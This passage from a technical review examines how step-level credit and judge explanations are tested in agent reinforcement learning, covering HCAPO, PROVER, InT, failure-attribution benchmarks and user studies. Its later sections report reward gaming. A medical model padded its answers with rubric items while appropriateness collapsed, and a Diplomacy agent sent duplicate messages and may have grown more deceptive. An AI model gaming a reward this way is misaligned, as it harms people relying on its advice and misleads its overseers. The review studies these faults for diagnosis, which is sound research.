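Here $h$ is the probability of the action given the final state $s_{\text{final}}$, $\pi$ is its ordinary probability, and $R$ is the reward on the final turn, $T$. If knowing that the search succeeded makes opening the son's biography four times as likely, the ratio $h/\pi$ is 4 and that step gets more of the credit. To estimate $h$, a program adds the successful ending to the model's prompt and reads the probability of the action the model took. It then normalises the result and combines it with the usual GRPO advantage.

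Tan and colleagues call the ratio a "causal filter", but they consider the ordinary probability of an action too hard to calculate, so they divide by the average hindsight probability of all the steps in the rollout instead. This can reverse the ranking of the steps. Suppose clicking the first search result has a probability of 0.8 whether or not the model knows the ending, while opening the son's biography rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The true ratios are 1 and 4. With only these two steps, the average hindsight probability is 0.6, so the method gives 1.33 to the routine click and 0.67 to the decisive choice. A temperature setting changes the size of this gap and clipping limits it, but neither restores the correct order. In a failed rollout, $R$ is 0, so every $Q_t$ is 0 and the method can't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

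HCAPO still works well in training. Compared with GRPO, it raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop. A method can therefore improve an agent even if its credits don't match the difference each step made.

In Haiyue Zhang's audit, the methods' scores matched the replay contrasts poorly. The audit computed the Spearman correlation between the two for each rollout. For the adapted version of HCAPO, the median over 37 rollouts was 0.019, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the judge, the median over 32 rollouts was 0.114. This is small, but random rearrangements of the judge's scores rarely produced a median as high. A second test compared the judge's correlations with those from one particular shuffle of its scores. The median difference was 0.026, with an interval that included zero.

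Noise in the contrasts, which used only three continuations per action, tends to pull these correlations towards zero even for a good judge. With 16 continuations, the judge's median correlation was 0.775, but only 13 rollouts had enough variation to compute a correlation, and the interval ran from 0 to 0.775. The evidence therefore fits both a judge that ranks steps badly and one that ranks them fairly well in the rollouts where a ranking is possible.

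Haiyue Zhang also tested a more practical use of the scores, which is to help rescue failed rollouts. For each of 30 failures, Zhang used a score to pick the least promising of four turns. Zhang then used the first bank of continuations to find the alternative that had succeeded most often at that turn, and the second bank to measure how well that alternative did. Besides the judge and HCAPO, Zhang tried a simple rule that picks the turn where the model was least confident of its action.

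With HCAPO and with the confidence rule, the chosen alternative succeeded 8.54 percentage points more often than a repeat of the original action at the same turn. This shows that replay found better actions, but not that the scores found the right turns. Testing the scores requires comparing their turns with randomly chosen ones, using the same rule to pick the alternative. In that comparison, the advantage fell to 3.33 points (interval −2.1 to 13.3). For the judge, it was 3.54 points (interval 0 to 9.0).

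These comparisons neither establish an advantage over random choice nor rule out a useful one. A 3.33-point difference is 16 extra successes in 480 continuations (16 for each of 30 failures), and the judge's 3.54-point difference is 17. HCAPO and the confidence rule picked the same turn in 23 of the 30 failures, so their matching results are not independent evidence.

In a short experiment, Haiyue Zhang also trained one copy of a smaller agent with credit that used knowledge of the outcome and another with credit that didn't. Both copies succeeded at 77 of 128 tasks before training. After six updates, the first succeeded at 70 and the second at 72. Only 7 of the 96 groups of rollouts in the first copy's training contained both successes and failures, so knowing the outcome had little chance to matter.

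The audit covers only scores, so the correlations would be the same regardless of the quality of any reasons the judge might have written beside them. The correlations also come from one judge and one simulated environment, with an agent that did not change during the measurements.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Many developers only want to know which step broke a failed rollout, not a full ranking. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) made this a separate research problem and introduced the Who&When benchmark, with logs from 127 multi-agent language-model systems. Given the log of a failed run, a method has to name the agent most responsible and the exact step where the error occurred. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. According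 to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), the benchmark has 184 logs, 126 from automatically generated systems and 58 from a hand-designed system, and human experts agreed on the labels over several rounds.

Language models find the agent much more often than the step. *FALAT* (2026), a method that searches a log by following the dependencies between steps, reports these results for its best configurations and for Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the models it tested without such a search:

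| Exact step found | Automatically generated systems | Hand-designed system |
|---|---|---|
| *FALAT* | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 38.8% | 18.9% |

*FALAT* named the right agent in 68.0% and 73.0% of cases. On the hand-designed system, its best score rose to 53.4% when an answer within five steps of the label counted as correct. That allowance is generous for a short rollout, since it would accept any answer from step 1 to step 8 in the ten-step bridge search. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, so current models may do better.

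Some of the misses may be defensible answers. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes labels for single steps as costly and often ambiguous, because identifying the decisive step can take considerable expertise. In the bridge search, one expert might blame step 3, where the agent opened the wrong biography, while another might blame step 4, where it didn't notice the dates. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with 289 expert-labelled cases that allow for several perspectives on the same failure. According to *DeFA* (2026), Who&When Pro, a larger successor to the original benchmark, also accepts more than one answer for some logs.

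Even perfect agreement with the experts wouldn't show that changing the step would have changed the outcome. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore doesn't use the experts' labels and scores a diagnosis by whether acting on it makes the failed rollout succeed. This is closer to a test of credit, but a diagnosis of the wrong step can still score well. Suppose a model blames step 6 of the bridge search and replaces it with a note that these records concern the father and the agent should look for the son. The search would probably recover, although the mistake happened at step 3. *ReplayRCA* acknowledges that a repair can work without being made at the earliest cause.

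*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes that anyone who reports that an agent failed because of something in its history should remove or replace that thing and run the agent again, or use an estimate checked against such runs. They should also show that an unedited restored rollout behaves like a live one, since otherwise a difference in outcome might come from the restoration.

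Another weakness of judges is that seeing what happened after a step can change which step they hold responsible. This matters for credit because judges usually read a rollout after it has ended. He et al. asked a judge to pick the responsible step in 70 coding rollouts, using the same instructions but varying whether it could see what happened after the step it was scoring. When it could, it picked a later step than it had otherwise in 59 rollouts, the same step in 10 and an earlier one in 1. The average shift was more than half the length of the rollout. Two other judges shifted in the same direction on a smaller set.

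When the judge saw the full record, it chose a step that opened or revealed one of the right files 90% of the time, compared with 41% of all steps. It seems to have looked for steps related to the solution and favoured late ones. He and colleagues argue that a judge can't isolate the effect of a step if it also sees the consequences. The shift shows that seeing the consequences changes the verdict, but not that it makes the verdict worse. In the bridge search, for example, a judge might need to see step 10 to realise that the biography at step 3 was the father's. The study didn't estimate any step's effect with enough certainty to settle which verdicts were right.

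A judge's labels for which steps count as progress can also differ from labels produced in other ways. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for estimating, before an agent acts, whether the action will advance the task. Evaluating the method required step labels, and the paper compares two sources of them. A fixed rule counted a step as productive only if it matched a reference action recorded in the dataset. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, was instructed to also accept harmless exploration and other valid routes.

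The rule and the judge agreed on 74% to 82% of steps, and most disagreements were steps that the rule labeled unproductive and the judge labeled productive. For the agent that used GPT-5.4 on AMEX, a set of smartphone tasks, the judge raised the share of productive steps from 68.7% to 87.5%. It changed 18.9% of all steps from unproductive to productive and 0.2% the other way, so it overturned about 60% of the rule's "unproductive" labels. On Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, the share rose from 19.4% to 31.7%.

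This looks like leniency, and Zeng and colleagues attribute it to the instructions they gave. The rule may well be too strict, since an agent that takes a different route to the same page gets no credit. Zeng and colleagues point out that agreement between the labels doesn't establish which are better. Neither set of labels measures what a step changed. A harmless look at an irrelevant menu is productive by the judge's standard, but replay would give it a contrast of about zero. A reader who finds "this step was productive" in a training log has to know which meaning the judge was using.

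### Acting on the judge's claim

A judge may be poor at measuring credit but good at guessing where to measure it. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes PROVER, a method that separates these two tasks. The judge receives one successful rollout and short previews of the failed ones from the same group. It can search the failures for recurring difficulties, then picks a segment of up to four turns that may explain why the rollout succeeded.

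The program doesn't turn the judge's opinion into a score. It restores the rollout to the point just before the segment and runs eight fresh continuations, then does the same from the point just after it. The estimated advantage is the difference in success rates,

$$\hat{\Delta} = \hat{V}_{\text{after}} - \hat{V}_{\text{before}}.$$

If this estimate is positive, the program adds it to the GRPO advantage of the tokens in the segment; otherwise, the segment gets no bonus. Suppose two of eight bridge searches succeed, so that each success has an advantage of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ (PROVER doesn't divide by the standard deviation). The judge picks the turn that opened the son's biography. Two of the eight continuations started before that turn succeed, compared with six of the eight started after it. The estimate is +0.5, so the advantage rises to 1.25 for the tokens in that turn and stays at 0.75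 for the rest of the rollout.

Jung and colleagues tested PROVER on ALFWorld, WebShop and a task of answering questions with a search tool. With a 4-billion-parameter model, PROVER averaged 64.4%, compared with 60.1% for GRPO and 62.3% for *CriticSearch*, which turned the same judge model's verdicts directly into credit. With a 2-billion-parameter model, PROVER averaged 59.4%, GRPO 54.1% and CriticSearch 54.3%. Giving GRPO as many extra rollouts as PROVER used did not improve its performance. PROVER needed little extra computation because it checks only two points in one rollout per group. For the larger model, it generated 2% to 17% more text than GRPO.

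The choice of segment mattered. When a program picked segments at random, the larger model's performance fell from 98.3% to 94.0% on ALFWorld, from 47.9% to 42.4% on WebShop and from 47.0% to 42.8% on the search task. On the search task, 62.5% of the standard judge's segments had a positive estimate, compared with 19.5% of the random ones, although the random ones were longer. This is some of the best evidence that a language model can locate the steps that matter, but more than a third of the judge's picks found no support. With GPT-5.4, a larger judge, 58.5% of the picks had a positive estimate, and the trained agents performed worse.

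An estimate from only eight continuations is noisy, though. Where half of all continuations succeed, a segment that changes nothing would still get a positive estimate about 40% of the time. Jung and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for a given segment, but the program keeps only positive estimates, so such a segment would earn an average bonus of about 0.10.

PROVER also compares a segment with what the model would usually do, rather than with leaving the segment out. Suppose the model always opens the article that names the engineer. Continuations from before and after that step would succeed equally often, so its estimated advantage would be zero, even though no search could succeed without it. Zero is the right estimate for training, which doesn't need to reinforce a step the model always takes, but it would mislead someone who asked which steps the success depended on.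 Because PROVER picks segments only from successful rollouts, it would never test whether step 3 ruined the failed search.

PROVER checks which turn a written explanation credits, but not the reason it gives. A judge might pick the right turn because it opened the son's biography or because its search query was short, and the continuations would produce the same number either way. VICT, by contrast, records what an action changed but doesn't test whether the change was needed.

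*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), short for *intervention training*, tests more of the content. A model has to compare its own failed solution to a mathematics problem with a reference solution, identify its first error, and write a single corrected step to replace it. The model then continues from the correction. If it now succeeds more often, the correction was useful.

They tried this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 334 problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The table compares four places from which the model can continue.

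| Continuing from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| the steps before the error, plus the error | 0.0713% | 29 |
| the steps before the error | 0.0726% | 31 |
| the same steps, plus a correction written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |
| the same steps, plus a correction written without it | 0.171% | 47 |

The correction raised the success rate 22-fold, from about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 64. Yang and colleagues then trained the model to write such corrections in place of its errors. After further reinforcement learning, its accuracy was nearly 14% higher than the original model's on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

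The first two rows of the table show that removing the supposed error and letting the model try again made almost no difference. By PROVER's measure, the step that the model blamed had an advantage of about zero, because the steps the model usually wrote in its place were no better. Measured against the correction, the same step was about 1.5 percentage points worse. On these problems, the model would almost certainly have failed even without the blamed step, though a reader told that a solution "went wrong at step 12" might assume otherwise.

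The large gain in the third row may also have come either from fixing the error or from passing on part of the reference solution. Yang and colleagues discarded corrections that contained the final answer, but a single sentence can still reveal the method that the rest of the solution needs. The fourth row is consistent with both explanations, because a model without the reference solution is worse at finding errors and has no reference solution to pass on. To separate the two, an experimenter could insert an equally informative hint at a step that the model considered correct. If success rose just as much, that would suggest the gain came from the hint rather than the diagnosis.

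## Do the explanations help people find faults in training?

A faithful explanation may not help a developer, and an unfaithful one may lead a developer to a real fault by luck, so experimenters have to measure usefulness by giving explanations to people with a specific task. The task might be to predict what an agent will do, find a fault in its reward, or repair that fault, and an explanation that helps with one of these may not help with the others.

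Prediction is easier to test than fault-finding or repair. An experimenter shows people new situations and compares the guesses of those who saw explanations with those of people who didn't. A test of fault-finding needs training runs with faults that the experimenter knows about. It also needs some sound runs, to show whether readers report faults that aren't there. To test a repair, a developer has to change the reward, train again and measure the result with something other than the reward.

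Most user studies have tested something close to prediction. The evidence on finding and repairing faults comes mainly from researchers debugging their own systems.

### What readers learn about an agent

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents with different priorities. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right. For each pair of reward types, participants had to say which one the agent put first, or whether it was indifferent. The results cover 127 people for the driving task, Highway, and 159 for the video game Pacman.

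Some participants saw a policy summary, which is a selection of the moments when the agent's choice mattered most, and the rest saw moments picked at random. Some also saw reward decomposition, shown as bars for how much reward of each type the agent expected. The bars improved people's answers in both tasks, with p-values of 0.014 to 0.018 in Highway and below 0.001 in Pacman. Adding the policy summary to the bars did not improve answers further in either task.

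Showing people both the summary and the bars may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. For the driving agent's preference for speeding up over changing lanes, 55% of answers were right with both, 44% with the bars alone, 26% with the summary alone and 18% with neither. For a Pacman agent that slightly preferred eating ghosts to eating ordinary pills, the figures in the same order were 31%, 20%, 30% and 12%. There were three possible answers, so guessing would be right a third of the time, and no group did better than that on the Pacman question.

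The task also suited the bars, which show how much the agent expects from each type of reward. Participants were asked nearly the same thing, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given the bars an advantage. Participants who saw the bars did better than those who saw video summaries but were no more confident or satisfied, so people's ratings of an explanation are a poor substitute for measuring what they learn from it.

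In an earlier experiment, reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people with no training in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, they guessed which object the agent would attack. Depending on their group, they then saw its choice with reward bars, with saliency maps (which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's estimates), with both or with neither. Accuracy varied a lot between decisions, and no group showed signs of improving with practice. When participants described at the end how the agent made its decisions, only those who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither.

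The same experiment produced some evidence about finding faults. The agent's estimates included heavy penalties for damaging friendly units, even when it was attacking an enemy. The trained agent never seemed to attack a friend if it had another target, so the problem was hard to see from its behaviour. The penalties came from a learning algorithm that takes into account the random moves an agent makes while exploring. All eight participants who noticed this "paranoia" had seen the reward bars. About half of all participants saw the bars, so if the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight had seen them would be roughly 1 in 256. But most people who saw the bars didn't mention the problem, and nobody had asked them to look for one.

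### Summaries of a training run

Reward bars explain an agent's estimates in numbers. The closest test of written explanations is *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a large Qwen model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. One language model summarised the game records, first one by one and then in batches. Another read the batch summaries and wrote 14 hypotheses about how the agent's behaviour had changed during training, for instance that it had become more deceptive.

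They also produced hypotheses with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that splits a language model's internal activity into many features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. They applied it to a separate model as it read the game records, looked for features whose activity rose or fell over the agent's training, and grouped related ones. One group showed that the agent increasingly wrote as if it were Napoleon.

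Three developers of the training environment rated the hypotheses, and on average they called the summary-based ones helpful 90% of the time and the grouped features 85%. Yan and colleagues then tested whether the hypotheses helped language models tell early training from late. They showed the models two short passages, one from each period, and asked which came later. Seeing the hypothesis significantly improved the answers for 3 of the 14 summary-based hypotheses and 26 of the 29 grouped features.

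They gave the same task to 32 people, using 18 hypotheses. Accuracy fell with five of the six summary-based hypotheses and rose with seven of the twelve based on features. The one summary-based hypothesis that helped was that the agent increasingly turned against Germany. Nobody answered correctly with another summary-based hypothesis, that the agent had less and less trouble with its tools.

These results are rough. The participants gave 277 answers, or about eight per hypothesis when they were shown it and eight when they weren't. The paper describes comparing answers on identical pairs of passages, but its reported gains and losses all imply the same baseline of 48%, so a hypothesis that happened to come with difficult passages would look harmful. The passages were also only 250 tokens long. "The agent takes more risks" may be true of whole games and still mislead someone who sees a few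 sentences, and Yan and colleagues suggest that this put the summary-based hypotheses at a disadvantage. The study shows that experts can find a hypothesis helpful even when it doesn't help people make a simple judgement, but it doesn't show that the summaries were false.

The features were more useful for debugging. The reward included 0.02 points for each message sent, and one feature showed that the agent was sending duplicate messages. While investigating this, the researchers noticed that the agent had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, and a keyword search confirmed both behaviors. A description of the reward would have explained the duplicate messages but not the duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing.

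In another case, the researchers compared the successful training run with one that had stopped improving. The rewards looked alike until the ninth batch, but the features differed from the sixth onward, mainly because only the successful agent was learning to use the tool that ends a phase of the game. This difference could have given a useful early warning, but the researchers found it afterwards by comparing the two runs, and a developer watching a single run would have no successful run to compare it with.

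Yan and colleagues added ten of the feature-based hypotheses to an untrained model's prompt, rather than repairing the reward and training again. The model's average game score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006, which fits a calculation with 20 games in each condition, but the paper describes ten. With ten, the difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, if the reported spreads are standard deviations. Even a reliable gain would show only that the hypotheses describe good ways to play.

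### Editing answers to see what pays

A developer can also look for a fault by editing an answer and checking how the reward changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) does this for medical advice, where a judge marks each answer against a rubric and the reward is the usual sum of the points. The researchers took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made one kind of change at a time, and had the judge mark them again.

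Naming a concrete item from the rubric, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Paraphrasing alone added about 1 point, so the effects of the deletion and the needless test are no larger than the noise. If the effects add up, a model could drop the crucial advice, name one more rubric item and still gain about 6 points.

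Each criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward however hard it is to meet, and naming things is easier than deciding how urgent a case is, so a model with 4 billion parameters learned to write answers of about 11,700 characters instead of 3,000. Its score on rubrics like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for appropriateness, based on doctors' criteria that training hadn't used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one emergency, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

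The judge's instructions forbade explanations, so written reasons played no part in the diagnosis. They might not have helped much anyway, because a reason for a single mark, such as "the answer mentions staying hydrated", can be true and faithful even when the fault lies in how the program adds up the marks.

The test needs no training, but it isn't quite a forecast. The researchers chose edits that mirror what trained models do, so they already had an idea of where to look. They also ran it in other subjects, with a common measure of appropriateness for all four:

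| Subject | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested material | Appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |

Appropriateness fell most where naming was rewarded most. But it fell more in science, where naming was not rewarded, than in dialogue, and it rose in writing, although unrequested material was highly rewarded there. The researchers attribute the fall in science to added material but do not explain the rise in writing. A developer could learn from the edits what a reward encourages, but not how much harm this would do.

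They tested the diagnosis by grouping the criteria, without rewording them, and giving points for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Naming an item then lowered the reward by 0.3 points. A model trained this way reached 34.9 for appropriateness, recovering about a third of the loss. Rewriting the groups and adding conditions that void them raised this to 36.8. The way the points were added was therefore a cause of the decline, but these changes fell far short of fully reversing it.

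### A judge that passed the wrong test

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, describes a case where the fault was in a judge's labels. The task was to land a simulated spacecraft on the left half of a pad. The simulator's usual reward ignores which half the spacecraft lands on, so Yu used a language model as the judge and gave it the requirement. Every 20 steps, the judge ranked text descriptions of how the attempts went from that point on, and training used only these rankings.

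Before training, Yu checked the judge on pairs in which one craft had landed on the left and the other on the right. It chose the left landing 98% of the time. But in all five training runs with this judge, the agent crashed in every episode. The table gives the results at the end of training. In it, "correct comparisons" are rankings computed from the true goal.

| Training signal | Landed | Crashed | Left share |
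|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| Correct comparisons | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Judge, first descriptions | 0% | 100% | none to count |
| Judge, second descriptions | 27% | 30% | 99% |

The left share covers every episode that didn't end in a crash, including those that ran out of time. With the second descriptions, 43% of episodes ran out of time, so the 99% left share doesn't mean that the agent nearly always landed on the left. The landing rate also varied widely between the five runs.

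Yu traced the failure to the initial check. A beginner crashes almost every time, so early in training the judge had to compare crashes with each other, and the check hadn't included such pairs. The descriptions also left out the craft's speed and whether its legs were touching the ground, which made a near-landing hard to tell from a high-speed impact. The second descriptions added both. The judge's accuracy rose from 74% to 78% on clearly different crashes but stayed at 53%, close to chance, on nearly equal ones.

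The judge returned only rankings, so no written explanation helped to find this fault. If the judge had explained why it ranked one crash above another, a reader could have noticed that it never mentioned speed. But it could also have written that one craft came down more gently, and only a reader who checked the description would have seen that nothing in it supported this.

Yu attributes the remaining gap in landings to the nearly equal crashes, but other results in the same paper cast doubt on this. According to Yu's analysis, mistakes between nearly equal outcomes cancel out on average. In a simulation on the ordinary landing task with about a quarter of the labels reversed, the final score was 258 when the mistakes were between nearly equal outcomes and 70 when they could affect any pair, compared with 262 without mistakes. The judge's mistakes on clearly different crashes may therefore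 matter more. One could test this by correcting only the labels for nearly equal crashes in one training run and only those for clearly different crashes in another, and comparing the number of landings.

### False leads

A plausible but unfaithful explanation can lead an engineer to the wrong fault. The judges that Tapwal and colleagues studied often praised a padded summary for its detail. An engineer who believed that explanation might rewrite the instructions about detail without fixing the preference for length.

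An explanation can mislead even when each part is accurate. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) points out that a summary of each agent's most likely sequence of tasks may not match what the team is most likely to do together. For example, two robots might each start in the kitchen more often than anywhere else but never start there at the same time.

One reply is that a false lead does little harm if someone checks it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) takes this view of saliency maps. It found that researchers often use the maps to support subjective claims that nobody could prove wrong, and it recommends treating the maps as a source of hypotheses to test by changing something in the agent's environment.

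In both debugging cases, the researchers dismissed a false lead in this way. The medical model's answers had become four times as long, so length seemed an obvious cause. Halving the length limit in training made the answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness barely changed, at 27.1 instead of 26.0. In a separate test of judges, Yu found that the descriptions called some craft "still flying" when the craft were already on the ground. Yu expected that correcting this would improve the judges' accuracy, but it made no measurable difference. The judging for the whole test cost less than $12.

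Checking isn't always cheap. Yan and colleagues spent about $30,000 on training, so an engineer working at that scale can't retrain the model to test every idea. A weak check can also seem to confirm a wrong explanation. Suppose an engineer thinks the medical model went wrong because it drifted too far from its starting point. A strong penalty for drifting raises appropriateness to 49.3, which would seem to confirm this. But the rubric score falls to 28.4, close to the untrained model's 26.6, because the penalty has stopped most of the learning.

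The reply also covers only explanations that raise suspicion. If a judge gives a sensible reason for every score, an engineer may conclude that the reward is sound and look no further. False reassurance can therefore last much longer than a false alarm, which gives the engineer a specific lead to check.

### Planting a fault

None of these studies measured whether written explanations help people find a reward fault known to the experimenter. An experimenter could test this by planting faults in otherwise sound training runs. For example, the judge's instructions in one run might award extra points for bulleted lists, while a program in another might apply each step's score to the step after it. The experimenter would first confirm that each fault had changed the agent's behaviour, perhaps with a measure of traits such as Trait Selection Decomposition, and would include some runs without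 faults.

Engineers would then get the rollouts and the training log, with a time limit. One group would also see the judge's written reasons for each score, a second would see those reasons shuffled among steps, and a third would see none. The experimenter would record how long each engineer took to name the fault, how many never did, and how often engineers reported a fault in a run that had none.

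When shuffling the reasons, the experimenter should swap them only between steps with the same score. Otherwise, a reason that praises a step could appear beside a low score, and the mismatch would look like a fault. Shuffling within a run also keeps some real information, because if half the reasons mention bulleted lists, a reader will notice this in any order. Swapping reasons with a run on the same task that has a different fault would remove that clue.

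Engineers may still notice the swap when a comment about a biography appears beside a search query. A fourth group could therefore get reasons from a language model that sees the step and its score but not the judge's instructions or output. These reasons would fit the step and sound convincing without drawing on what produced the score. If engineers found faults as quickly with them as with the judge's own reasons, the judge's reasons would be useful only as a commentary on the rollout. If engineers were slower with them than with no reasons, the plausible text would be hindering their search.

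What a faithful reason can reveal also depends on where the fault lies. A judge could mention that it rewarded the bullets, but it couldn't report that a program later moved its score to the wrong step. An engineer might still notice that the judge praised one step and the bonus went to the next. The results should therefore be reported separately for faults in the judge's instructions and faults in the arithmetic.

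Such a test would need many more people than the three developers who rated Yan and colleagues' hypotheses. If 60% of engineers found a fault with the judge's reasons and 40% did with shuffled reasons, the test would need about 95 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. It would need fewer if each person examined several runs. The experimenter could also let each engineer change the reward, train the agent again and measure the result on criteria that neither the reward nor the engineer had used. Yu's lander runs cost about $5 each, so testing one repair from each of 380 engineers would cost about $1,900 on a task of that size.
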